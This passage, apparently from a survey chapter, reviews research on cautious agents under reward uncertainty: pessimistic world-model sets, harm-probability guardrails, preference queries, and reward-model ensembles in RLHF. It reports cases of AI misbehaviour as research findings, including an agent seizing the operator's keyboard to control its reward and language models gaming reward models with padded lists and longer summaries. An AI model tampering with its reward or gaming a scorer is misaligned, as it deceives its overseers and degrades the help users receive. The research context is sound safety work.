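One way to avoid leaving out the truth is to make the set very large. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) does this with a set of world models. Each model gives the probability of the next observation and reward, based on everything that has happened so far and the agent's next action. Two models can differ only in the reward that follows an event that hasn't happened yet, so the set can also represent uncertainty about the objective. Unlike the lava robot, this agent sees its true rewards, which lie between 0 and 1.

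The agent adds models to its set in decreasing order of posterior probability until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. Suppose five models have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01. With β = 0.8 the agent keeps the first two, and with β = 0.97 it keeps the first four. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected return across the models in the set.

An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent samples a world model and a model of the mentor from its posteriors and computes the return the mentor would get in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the agent's worst-case value is zero, meaning that every option might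 be a disaster.

The safety result concerns an event E that has never happened, such as the robot's first step on lava. The true world model μ has a twin, μ_E, which is identical to μ until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until E happens, both models make the same predictions, so no evidence can change their relative probabilities. If the twin is in the agent's set, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks an action with a positive worst-case value or, if there isn't one, hands the choice to the mentor.

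The twin drops out of the set only if its posterior probability falls to 1 − β or lower. By a standard inequality, the chance that the true model's posterior ever falls to a fraction x of its prior is at most x, and the twin's posterior falls in proportion. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice is therefore at least

1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E)

where w(μ_E) is the twin's prior probability. If that is one in a million and the designer accepts a 1 percent chance of failure, β has to be 0.99999999.

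The designers do not have to describe E or recognize it. However, the agent's prior must give positive probability to the true world model and to the mentor's actual policy. The set of world models must also include every one that a program can compute within certain time and memory limits, and a program must be able to detect E within somewhat tighter time limits. By setting these limits, the designers choose how complicated an event the theorem covers.

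The result applies to both harmful and welcome novelties. If β is high enough, the agent will not be the first to drive over lava or to pick up a pot of gold. The theorem does not cover events that have already happened. Once someone has broken a vase, "a vase breaks" is no longer unprecedented, though "this particular vase breaks" still is for an unbroken vase.

Some new events are unavoidable. If E is the arrival of the 5,000th time step, every action leads to it. An agent with the corresponding twin in its set therefore assigns every action a worst-case value of zero and leaves that step to the mentor. When rewards continue after that step, the agent can rule out the twin.

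Cohen and Hutter also prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor approaches zero. Both results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to reach it. The agent does better than its mentor in a simple case where the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of 1/2. The agent ends up choosing the larger reward more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

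Cohen and Hutter also sketch a case closer to uncertainty about an objective, in which an operator types the agent's reward at a keyboard. The reward is whatever number someone enters under one world model, and a measure of how satisfied the operators are under another. An ordinary Bayesian agent might decide to seize the keyboard to see which model is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its set would expect little reward from doing so, because the operators would not be satisfied. They offer this as an informal argument and do not claim to have settled the matter.

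The main obstacle is computation. Their approximate algorithm considers every possible history up to a planning horizon, which is 459 steps for a discount factor of 0.99 and an allowed error of 0.01. Even with only eight possible combinations of action, observation and reward at each step, there would be more than 10⁴¹⁴ histories. The algorithm also picks the worst model again at every step, which makes it more pessimistic than the agent they define. They concede that the agent is tractable only when its class of world models is very simple, but a simple class is more likely to omit the true model.

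### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues aim for a guardrail that blocks an action if its probability of causing harm might be too high. They compare the agent's theories about the world, each of which predicts how likely harm is, to a committee in which one unknown member is right. The others could outvote that member, but the highest estimate on the committee is never lower than the right one. Bengio and colleagues then adjust for how plausible each theory is. The table gives an example with three theories.

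| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

The average prediction is about 0.10. Their first method picks the theory with the largest product, here B, and uses its prediction of 0.20 as the bound. Suppose the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, no two theories are the same, and the prior gives the true theory positive probability. Then there is some finite number of observations, which the result does not specify, after which the true chance of harm never exceeds the bound. At this stage, the bound of 0.20 is much too low if C is the true theory.

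An agent that changes its behavior as it learns does not produce independent observations of this kind. For this case, Bengio and colleagues keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the total probability of that theory and all more probable ones. For C, this ratio is 0.05, so α = 0.04 keeps all three theories and gives a bound of 0.90, while α = 0.1 excludes C and gives a bound of 0.20.

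They prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the true theory stays in the set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest prediction in the set is then a valid bound for every action. To choose α, the designer needs a lower limit on the prior probability of a theory nobody has identified. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, α has to be below about 0.00005.

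They tested the guardrails on an agent that repeatedly chose among ten options with uncertain rewards. Each episode lasted up to 25 steps but ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a threshold, so the most rewarding options were also the most dangerous. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. Lowering α to near 0 made it block almost everything, which left few explosions but also little reward. At intermediate values, its results were similar to those of a guardrail that used the average prediction.

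A bound on each action's risk does little to limit the total risk. If every action had a 10 percent chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps would be about 93 percent. With large values of α, the bound was also usually too low for actions with a 50 percent chance of causing harm, where it mattered most, though it was too high for many fairly safe actions.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem because some simple theories may predict harm from a harmless action and still fit any amount of data. The method also needs a source of data about harm, which they leave to future work. In the lava example, theories that differ only about lava keep their relative probabilities from the prior, so the guardrail works only if α is small enough to keep the theories that predict harm.

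### When every candidate misses the feature

All these guarantees assume that the set contains the truth. If it does not, more data may not help. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent observations, the posterior then settles on the theories statistically closest to the truth. These theories may predict familiar situations well and still be wrong about harm in an unfamiliar one.

A robot that records terrain only as color values can become certain of the wrong objective. Suppose each square has a red, green and blue value between 0 and 1, and every candidate objective is a weighted sum of the three.

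| Terrain | Red | Green | Blue | Intended score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dirt | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Grass | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Lava | 1 | 0 | 0 | never considered |

The three familiar terrains get their intended scores only when the weights are about 0.83 for red, 0.17 for green and −2.33 for blue. These weights give lava a score of 0.83, more than eight times the score of dirt.

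Allowing other scores for the familiar terrains does not solve the problem. With these colors, every weighted sum satisfies

lava = (1/3)·target + (5/3)·(dirt − grass)

Any candidate that gives the target a positive score and prefers dirt to grass must therefore give lava a positive score too. Lava's worst-case score over these candidates is positive, so a robot planning for the worst case has no reason to avoid it.

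The robot can see that lava has a new color, but none of its candidate objectives can reflect this. If the designer added a candidate that penalizes any color far from the three familiar ones, worst-case planning would avoid the lava, along with everything else in an unfamiliar color. If lava were the same color as dirt, any objective based on color would score them the same.

A robot might at least notice that none of its candidate objectives is right. Bobu and colleagues proposed that the robot estimate how well its best hypothesis explains what a person does. In their example, a person pushes a robot arm so that it carries a cup closer to the table. If even the best hypothesis explains the push poorly, the robot should learn less from it. This keeps the robot from drawing a false conclusion about the features it does have, though it doesn't reveal which feature is missing.

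The check works only if the missing feature has affected the person's behavior. Alice wrote her reward for an environment without lava, so her choice doesn't show that a feature is missing. In the color example, one candidate matches all three intended scores exactly. A good fit in the design environment is therefore weak evidence that the set contains the true objective.

### How much information a safe objective needs

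Marklund and colleagues' paper on consequentialist objectives raises a broader doubt about fixing any objective in advance. In their model, the designer has a true reward r* for every possible outcome and gives the agent a stated reward r̂. The designer does this without information about the environment beyond what r* itself contains. The agent then learns exactly which outcomes each policy would lead to, and maximizes r̂. Theorem 1 applies if the agent's expected true reward is at least a safety threshold V. The information that r̂ carries about r*, measured in bits, must then be at least

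(1/p) · [V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))]

Each outcome has some chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and p is the highest of these chances. The quantity q is slightly above the expected true reward from maximizing the best objective that contains no information about the designer's preferences or the environment.

If V is 0.5 and q is 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer must supply about 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. The requirement grows as p shrinks because any safe outcome the designer describes may be unattainable, so the objective has to identify many alternatives. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for an agent that maintains a company's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need to describe millions or billions of them.

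The theorem has strong conditions. The true rewards of different outcomes must be independent draws from the same distribution, so that learning one gives no information about another. The rewards must also be independent of which probability distributions over outcomes the agent can bring about. The lava robot example violates the first condition because a few weights determine the score of every route, so a designer who knew the right features would need to supply very little information.

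Theorem 2 allows some generalization by letting all outcomes within a known group have the same reward, while different groups remain independent. Marklund and colleagues doubt that this helps much, because if similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances, a whole group is hardly more attainable than one of its members. So how serious the problem is depends on whether human preferences reduce to a manageable number of shared features or consist of a vast number of unrelated judgments.

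The theorem's measure of catastrophe is also open to question. In their later paper, Marklund and colleagues call a definition they used in an early version of this work problematic because it relied on what a maximally competent agent with an unrelated goal would be likely to achieve, and that is not obvious.

### Whether the result covers a worst case

If the agent scores each outcome by the lowest reward that any candidate in a fixed set gives it, those scores form a single fixed reward function, so Marklund and colleagues' theorem applies. This function cannot carry more information about the true reward than the set does, so the set must contain at least as much information as a single safe objective would.

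An agent that maximizes its worst-case expected score across candidate reward functions can prefer a lottery to either of its outcomes, which an agent maximizing the expected value of a single reward function would never do. Suppose one candidate gives outcome X a reward of 1 and outcome Y a reward of 0, and another candidate does the reverse. X and Y each have a worst case of 0, but an even lottery between them has an expected score of 0.5 under both candidates, so the agent prefers the lottery.

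The information requirement still applies to a cautious agent, by an extension of their Lemma 6. By that lemma, an agent that maximizes the expected true reward given r̂ does at least as well on average as one that maximizes r̂ itself. By the same reasoning, under the theorem's conditions, no rule that uses only the candidate set and the list of attainable outcome distributions can do better on average than maximizing the expected true reward given the set. This expectation is a fixed objective, so the theorem applies to it.

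With a baseline, however, the agent can be safe even when the set contains no information about the true objective. Suppose the set contains every possible reward function between −1 and 1. Without a baseline, every outcome has a worst case of −1, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. If it instead scores outcomes relative to what would happen if it did nothing, any change is worse under some candidate, so it does nothing. In Marklund and colleagues' model, the best policy chosen without any information meets the safety threshold, and they describe such policies as useless but benign. If doing nothing is one of these policies, the agent is safe.

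The theorem does not rule this out, because the agent uses information about which outcome results from inaction, and a list of attainable outcomes does not include this. People have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so the outcome of inaction is likely to be much better than an arbitrary one. The protection is lost wherever inaction is dangerous, as it is for a car on a highway.

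To do anything useful, the agent needs a smaller set of candidate objectives. The designer has to remove the candidates under which a helpful action would be a loss, which requires information about what people want, but must keep the true objective. If the designer removes the true objective too, the agent can do worse than the baseline.

Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 3 gives some reason to think that modest improvements need little information. They penalize the agent for moving away from the best uninformed policies. If those policies are not always equally good in practice, then for any positive number of bits of information, some stated objective and penalty strength will improve on them. The proof builds this objective by adding noise to the true reward, so it does not show a designer how to find one or how strong to make the penalty. Such a penalty also limits how much good the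 agent can do. They also suggest letting the agent keep updating its objective as it acts, which their theorem on fixed objectives does not cover.

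## Narrowing the uncertainty by asking and observing

A cautious agent needs evidence about what people want before it can safely drop any candidate objectives, and acting cautiously doesn't provide that evidence. Suppose the lava robot drives around the lava every day. Its experience fits every possible lava weight equally well, so its posterior on that weight stays the same as its prior. Even driving onto the lava would not show it how much Alice minds. Alice may not correct it either, since she only sees a robot that arrives undamaged and a little late, so it could keep making the same detour forever.

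Worst-case planning doesn't give the robot a reason to ask Alice about the lava weight, either. In the earlier two-route example, the long route scored −8 whatever the weight was, and the short route scored −13, −4 or +5. If Alice told the robot the weight, it could take the better route and score −8, −4 or +5. The lowest of these is still −8, so a robot that looks only at the worst case would not give up any points for the answer. A robot that minimizes its largest regret does have a reason to ask, because the answer lowers that regret from 5 to 0. If the three weights are equally likely, the answer also improves the average score of a robot that would otherwise take the long route by about 5.7 points per trip. An agent that plans for the worst case therefore needs a different rule for deciding what to ask.

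### Choosing among candidate objectives

In Active Inverse Reward Design, Mindermann and colleagues replace the single reward Alice writes with a series of small choices. The agent shows her a few candidate rewards, and she picks the one that leads to the best behavior in the design environment. The agent then updates its posterior as in inverse reward design. The normalizing constant is hard to compute when she can write any reward, but here it has only one term per candidate.

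In the flight-booking example, Alice's final reward does not show whether she minds flying overnight, so the agent offers her two rewards that both ignore layovers. One leads to a 6-dollar overnight flight and the other to an 8-dollar daytime flight. Neither flight is the best available, but her choice of the second reward shows that she would pay more to fly by day. Comparisons like this can reveal much more than a single stated objective. With five possible rewards, a designer who makes no mistakes can identify only her favorite by writing one down, whereas her answers to pairwise questions can reveal her full ranking, out of 120 possible rankings.

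The agent picks the question with the greatest expected information about the true objective w:

information = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is how unsure the agent is about what Alice will answer. The second is how unsure it would be if it knew her true objective, which is above zero because she sometimes answers at random. Suppose two objectives are equally likely, and Alice would pick the reward that suits hers 90 percent of the time. The first term is 1 bit and the second is about 0.47, so the agent can expect to learn about 0.53 bits from her answer. If both rewards on offer led to the same behavior, both terms would be 1 bit and the agent would learn nothing.

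Checking every possible question takes too long, because there are about 75 million ways to choose five rewards from a pool of 100. The agent instead builds the question one reward at a time, adding whichever makes it most informative. This takes about 500 evaluations. In the experiments, this method worked as well as searching 10,000 random questions. In another version, Alice sets the weights of one or a few features while the agent fixes the rest at informative values.

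Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on a choice among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a 10 × 10 gridworld with 20 objects to approach or avoid. The agent usually started with a million candidate objectives and asked 20 questions about one training environment. The researchers then measured its regret in 100 new environments. Even with randomly chosen questions, small sets of rewards led to lower regret than full inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Selecting questions by how much information they were expected to provide lowered regret substantially further.

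One experiment also showed that the agent can become confident in the wrong objective. The true objective depended on combinations of features, but one version of the agent considered only weighted sums of the features. Its uncertainty fell as it asked questions, but its regret in new environments stayed high. An agent that considered the combinations did well, even though all its questions were about weighted sums.

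Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not resolve the uncertainty about lava. If the training environment contains no lava, Alice's answers cannot depend on the lava weight, so the expected information about that weight is zero for every question. The agent would ask all its questions about grass and dirt. Mindermann and colleagues suggest designing training environments that contain the missing features, but a designer can only do this for features she has thought of.

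### Learning about features as they appear

The agent can instead wait until it encounters a new feature and then ask. Panagiotis Liampas took this approach in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*. The agent stores the environments it encounters in use and asks questions about them once it has collected a batch. It carries the updated probabilities over to the next batch and plans cautiously in the meantime.

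Liampas tested the new method in a 12 × 12 gridworld with simulated answers. The simulated person answered each question separately for every environment in the batch. The original method, with a single training environment, came close to optimal after about 50 answers but never fully identified the true objective. With four batches of five environments and five questions per batch, the new method identified it after 30 answers. With ten environments per batch, a single question, answered ten times, was enough. When Liampas instead used one answer for a whole batch, the probabilities did not settle on any objective.

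In the experiment closest to the lava problem, each of six batches had five environments and two questions, and added features that had been absent before. The agent reached optimal performance after about 40 answers. While it was still very uncertain, the reward from its cautious routes varied only about half as much across the plausible objectives as the reward from routes planned for the average. In the experiments without new features, the cautious planner at first gave up a lot of reward, but this loss disappeared at about the time the ordinary planner became optimal. Answers can therefore end the deadlock, because the agent stops avoiding a feature once it learns the feature is harmless.

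The result for new features is hard to interpret, though. The agent has received forty answers by the end of the fourth batch, before it meets the features that the last two batches add. One possible explanation is that the agent chose from a fixed set of complete reward functions. Answers about familiar features could then rule out all but one function, which would also include weights for the features the agent had not met. A designer who never thought of lava could not provide a set of functions that links the right weight for grass to the right weight for lava.

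### Asking what the agent may change

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) starts from permissions instead of rewards. The agent sorts features into those it may change (free), those it must not change (locked), and those whose status it doesn't know (unknown). It treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise. Because people have limited patience, the agent may ask only once, about at most k features.

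In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest path crosses a clean carpet. Other paths require opening a door, and some of those also require moving a box that might contain something fragile. Only the user knows what is in the boxes. The robot first works out which features could matter by finding the best path for each possible set of permissions. It can ignore a third box and another door because none of those best paths changes them.

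It then looks for the question with the smallest maximum regret. Suppose the robot has a 12-step path that it knows is safe. It could also reach its goal in 4 steps by crossing the carpet, in 9 by opening the door, or in 6 by opening the door and moving a box. The robot loses 1 point per step and may ask about one feature.

| Question | Worst situation for this question | Robot's path | Path after the best other question | Regret |
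|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | Carpet locked, door free | 12 steps | 9 steps | 3 |
| Door | Door locked, carpet free | 12 steps | 4 steps | 8 |
| Box | Carpet free | 12 steps | 4 steps | 8 |

The robot asks about the carpet. If it could ask about two features, it would choose the carpet and the door, because permission to move the box is useless if the door has to stay shut.

In this scheme, the robot never changes a feature without permission, even when doing so would give it an attractive shortcut, and it uses regret only to decide what to ask. The robot therefore stays just as safe if it chooses questions using a rough approximation, though the answers may be less useful.

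Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 random layouts of a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets, each of which the user might or might not want kept clean. It matched an exhaustive search and took much less time. A greedy method often found equally good questions when the robot could ask about only a few carpets, but did worse as that number grew. The method's advantage over the others was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets, and almost disappeared when it could ask about nearly all of them.

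The robot in those tests always had a safe path to fall back on. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, dropped this assumption. A robot with no such path could stay safe by standing still, so they also required it to reach its goal. It asks one question at a time until it finds a safe path or proves that none exists, using as few questions as possible on average.

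Asking first about the feature most likely to be free can take more questions than necessary. Suppose there are two paths, and both change feature 1. One also changes feature 2, and the other also changes feature 3. Feature 1 has a 50 percent chance of being free, and the others have a 60 percent chance each. Starting with feature 1 takes 1.7 questions on average, because a "no" rules out both paths. Prioritizing the features most likely to be free takes 2.24. In grids with 10 to 14 carpets, two fast approximate methods needed nearly as few questions as the optimal strategy. With 14 carpets, the optimal strategy took about 41 seconds to compute each question.

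### When one mistake is final

These methods let the robot ask before it acts, but they don't show how often it would have to ask over a long period. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this question when mistakes are irreparable. The agent in the paper can ask a mentor for help, like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent. Its payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and it tries to maximize the product of these probabilities. An agent that is 99.9 percent safe at every step has only about a 37 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps.

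Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in the standard setting, which has no catastrophes, their algorithm eventually does almost as well as the mentor while asking at a rate that approaches zero. So whether an agent can stop asking depends on whether it can learn from past answers what to do in new situations.

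In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts by itself if its situation is close to one it has already asked about, and asks for help otherwise. It never observes how likely its actions were to cause a catastrophe, since in reality people only find out whether one occurred. A long run without accidents therefore does not make it bolder, unlike the agent that adjusts its caution after each loss.

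Under this rule, the robot would ask about lava the first time it encountered any, as long as the lava looked different from everything it had already asked about. The designer has to choose how to measure closeness. If the robot's measurements make lava and red clay look almost the same, an earlier answer about clay could lead it to drive onto the lava without asking.

### What people have left intact

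A robot can get evidence about what people want from what they avoid, but not from what it avoids itself. Shah and colleagues consider a robot that has to cross a room to reach a purple door, with a vase in the way. Alice has been using the room, and the vase is still intact. If she hadn't cared about it, she would probably have broken it by now.

Suppose 40 percent of the convenient paths across the room go through the vase. If Alice doesn't care about the vase, it has a 60 percent chance of surviving each crossing. If she does care, she always walks around it. Starting from even odds, a robot that finds the vase intact after one crossing should be 62.5 percent sure that she cares. After ten crossings, it should be 99.4 percent sure.

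The full method considers everything Alice might have done before the robot arrived:

P(s₀ | w) = Σ P(past trajectory ending in s₀ | w)

Here s₀ is the state in which the robot finds the room, and w stands for the weights in an objective Alice might have. The model assumes that she usually chose good actions. The algorithm looks for the weights that make s₀ most likely, then adds the stated objective to the inferred one, multiplying the stated objective by a constant that sets its influence. In the room with the vase, the algorithm inferred a negative weight for broken vases, and the robot went around the vase.

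The robot can also infer tasks. In one gridworld, the stated objective was zero everywhere, but the robot found two apples in a basket that had been empty when Alice started. It inferred that she wanted apples and began picking them. Shah and colleagues are unsure this is desirable, because a robot might carry out an inferred task instead of the one Alice gave it.

The method had failed to protect a vase far from any path Alice would sensibly have taken. When the robot no longer knew where she had started, it avoided the vase. Some of the possible starting points would have taken her past it, so its survival became evidence of her preferences again. The robot could also still infer what to avoid when it assumed that Alice had been in the room longer than she really had. But it became worse at inferring tasks, since someone who picks only two apples in 100 steps doesn't seem to want apples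 much.

Krakovna and colleagues object that this method uses the starting state as its baseline. They expect this baseline to make the robot interfere in environments that change by themselves, much as it led their own agent to take the sushi off the conveyor belt.

They did not test this prediction on the method, but one of Shah and colleagues' experiments partly answers it. A toy train ran around a track, and the robot inferred no preference about the train's position because no such preference would help explain what it saw. A robot with a simple penalty on change immediately broke the train to keep it in place. The method can therefore recognize some changes as part of the environment. The sushi is a harder case because the model treats the robot's arrival as the end of Alice's activity, so a dish she is about to eat looks like one she chose to leave. The objection seems strongest when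 the robot arrives while people are in the middle of something.

The original algorithm considers every possible past, which is feasible only in small gridworlds. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, instead trained neural networks to simulate backward from the observed state. Their algorithm could reproduce some skills, such as balancing on the front leg, from a single snapshot of a simulated robot. They caution that a state can't replace other information about what people want. If Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, a robot can't tell from the mess how clean he would like it to be.

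People also value some things they had no part in arranging. Shah and colleagues point out that their method would not infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, because people did not put it there. The method also would not infer any preference about lava from a place that has never had any.

### The limits of asking

The agent can ask fewer questions if only a few unknown features matter, but it first has to find out which ones. In the worst case, Zhang and colleagues' method needs a separate plan for every combination of relevant features, or more than a million plans for 20 features. They suggest grouping features whose answers should agree, so that a robot could ask about one box and apply the answer to all the boxes. This reduces the number of questions but is risky if one box contains glass. The agent also doesn't have to resolve all its uncertainty. In Regan and Boutilier's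 method, it stops asking once the largest possible regret is acceptable, although checking this after every answer takes a lot of computation.

A more basic problem is that none of these experiments on asking questions involved real people. Mindermann and colleagues simulated Alice's answers using the same error model and setting that the agent used to interpret them. Liampas's simulated person knew the true objective, but a real designer would have to judge each reward by the behavior it produces. In Zhang and colleagues' work, the user understands every feature, and the robot treats each answer as certain. If 50 features should stay locked and a user wrongly gives permission 2 percent of the time, there is about a 64 percent chance of at least one mistaken permission, and correcting it later won't undo any irreversible effects.

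People may be especially unreliable about features they have never considered. Alice can say whether the robot may dirty a carpet, but if it asks about a chemical she has never heard of, she may say yes because she can't think of an objection. A pessimistic agent that trusted her answer would stop being cautious about the chemical, and she would lose that protection. The agent can reduce this risk by allowing for mistaken answers, but it needs some idea of which questions she is likely to get wrong.

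The agent also can't ask about a feature it cannot represent. The robot that sees only colors could ask Alice about red squares but not about heat. Krakovna and colleagues note that both the permission method and the inference from the state of the world rely on state features, which keeps them from being general. Lindner and colleagues' algorithm learns its features from data, but it does this separately from inferring preferences, because a single state contains too little information to show which features matter.

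In such cases people have to raise the matter themselves. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) gives the example of an agent that pushes a box over a rug because its model doesn't include the harm of dirtying the rug. Among the remedies it considers are learning from the user's feedback and changing the environment, for instance by moving the rug. Feedback after the event may be enough for a rug that someone can clean, but if the damage is irreversible, a person has to notice the danger before the agent acts, even though the agent has no reason to ask about it.

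## Pessimism with learned reward models and language-model agents

Developers of language models collect human judgments of responses, train a neural network called a reward model to predict those judgments, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model takes the place of an objective written by hand as a weighted sum of features, which these developers rarely use.

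The judgments are usually comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. If r(x, y) is the score for response y to prompt x, the developers fit the network so that

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

The reward model's scores are most reliable for responses like the ones people compared. During training, the language model moves toward less usual responses and can start producing some that the reward model scores too highly. Past a certain point, the score keeps rising while the responses get worse, which researchers call over-optimization.

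### Several networks in place of a posterior

A Bayesian posterior over the weights of a large network is impractical to compute, so researchers often train several reward models and treat them as the candidate set. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They tried the average of the five scores and two cautious rules:

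worst case: R(x, y) = minᵢ rᵢ(x, y)

variance penalty: R(x, y) = meanᵢ rᵢ(x, y) − λ · varianceᵢ rᵢ(x, y)

The table applies these rules to three responses, with three networks and λ = 0.5. The last column shows what people would think of each response.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Variance penalty | Worst case | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
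| Off-topic answer | 4.0, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.5 | −0.06 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Padded list | 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 0.3 |

Only one network scores the off-topic answer too high. This raises that answer's mean score above the plain answer's, but both cautious rules rank it below the plain answer. All three networks score the padded list too high, so it ranks first under every rule.

Taking the worst case across the networks' scores also requires a shared zero point, as in worst-case planning. Comparisons do not determine one, because adding a constant to all of a network's scores for a prompt leaves its predictions unchanged. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a training term that pulls the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero.

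Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained an ensemble of much smaller ones on its preferences. In one test, the language model wrote up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and the ensemble picked the best. The large model scored these picks up to about 30 percent higher than those of a single small model. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement, the gain rose to about 75 percent. The cautious rules showed no over-optimization in either case, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy.

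Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original language model:

R(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives response y, and π₀(y|x) is the original model's probability. Without this penalty, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. With β = 0.01, they eliminated it with no noticeable loss in performance. A single reward model needed β = 0.2 to do the same, which lowered performance considerably.

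These results show that an ensemble can correct errors that differ between networks. They are weaker evidence about unmodeled features, because the large reward model that supplied all the labels also produced the final scores. A harm that the labels didn't reflect would have been missing from those scores too.

### Errors that every network shares

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning five language models, pretrained with different random seeds, five times each. The reward models were about equally accurate on responses like those in their training data, but they often disagreed on new responses. Two reward models with different pretraining ranked different responses first out of 16 more than half the time, both for summaries of Reddit posts and for an assistant's answers.

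This disagreement made the ensembles useful. On the Reddit task, a larger reward model scored the response chosen by a single network above an ordinary one 85.3 percent of the time. Averaging the scores of five networks raised this to 87.3 percent when they had the same pretraining and 90 percent when their pretraining differed. The rule for combining scores generally made little difference, and taking the minimum score did worse overall than the alternatives, so diversity among the networks mattered more than pessimism.

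Eisenstein and colleagues also found five ways of gaming the score that no ensemble prevented. In the assistant task, lists made up about 8 percent of both the responses people preferred and those they rejected, but roughly half of the model's responses after training with the ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made it easier to avoid errors.

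The networks gave lists high scores even though people had not shown a preference for them. In inverse reward design, a feature keeps the full range of weights from the prior if the evidence has no bearing on it. A trained network instead gives a single score to a response with that feature. Networks with the same architecture and similar training may give similar scores, so the ensemble can show little uncertainty about a feature even when none of its members learned its value from people. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from their training data.

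Strong optimization makes a shared error much worse. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the known solution to training with the penalty above, which gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β)

If the reward model overrates a response by 1 point, the response's weight is too large by a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 7 when β = 0.5 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that training on an ensemble approaches the result of training on the true reward as the number of networks grows, if the networks' errors are unbiased. If every network overrates the response by 1 point, adding more networks does not reduce the factor.

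### Looking for novelty instead of disagreement

Ensembles of large networks also take a lot of memory and computing power. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives this as a reason to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. Some newer methods estimate uncertainty by measuring how unfamiliar a response is, which could also catch errors that the members of an ensemble would share.

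A derivation in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) comes close to the treatment of the lava weight. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum w·h(y) of features that the network computes. The derivation considers every set of weights that differs from w by only a limited amount on familiar responses, and takes the lowest reward any of them gives:

w·h(y) − √B · √(h(y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h(y))

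Σ describes how the features vary across familiar responses, and B sets how far the weights may differ. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 1 and 0.0001 across those responses. One unit of the first then adds a penalty of √B, and one unit of the second adds 100√B. The less a feature varied in the familiar data, the larger its penalty per unit. This works only for features that the network computes, so it doesn't help with features the network cannot represent.

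In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measure novelty with a second, smaller network trained on typical responses to predict the reward model's internal activity. Its predictions are worse for unusual responses, so the method subtracts a multiple of the network's error from the reward. In their main test, a small language model wrote 512 answers to each question, and each method picked one. The table shows the percentage of correct picks.

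| Questions | Reward only | Reward minus novelty | Least novel answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| Harder mathematics | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| Varied reasoning problems | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

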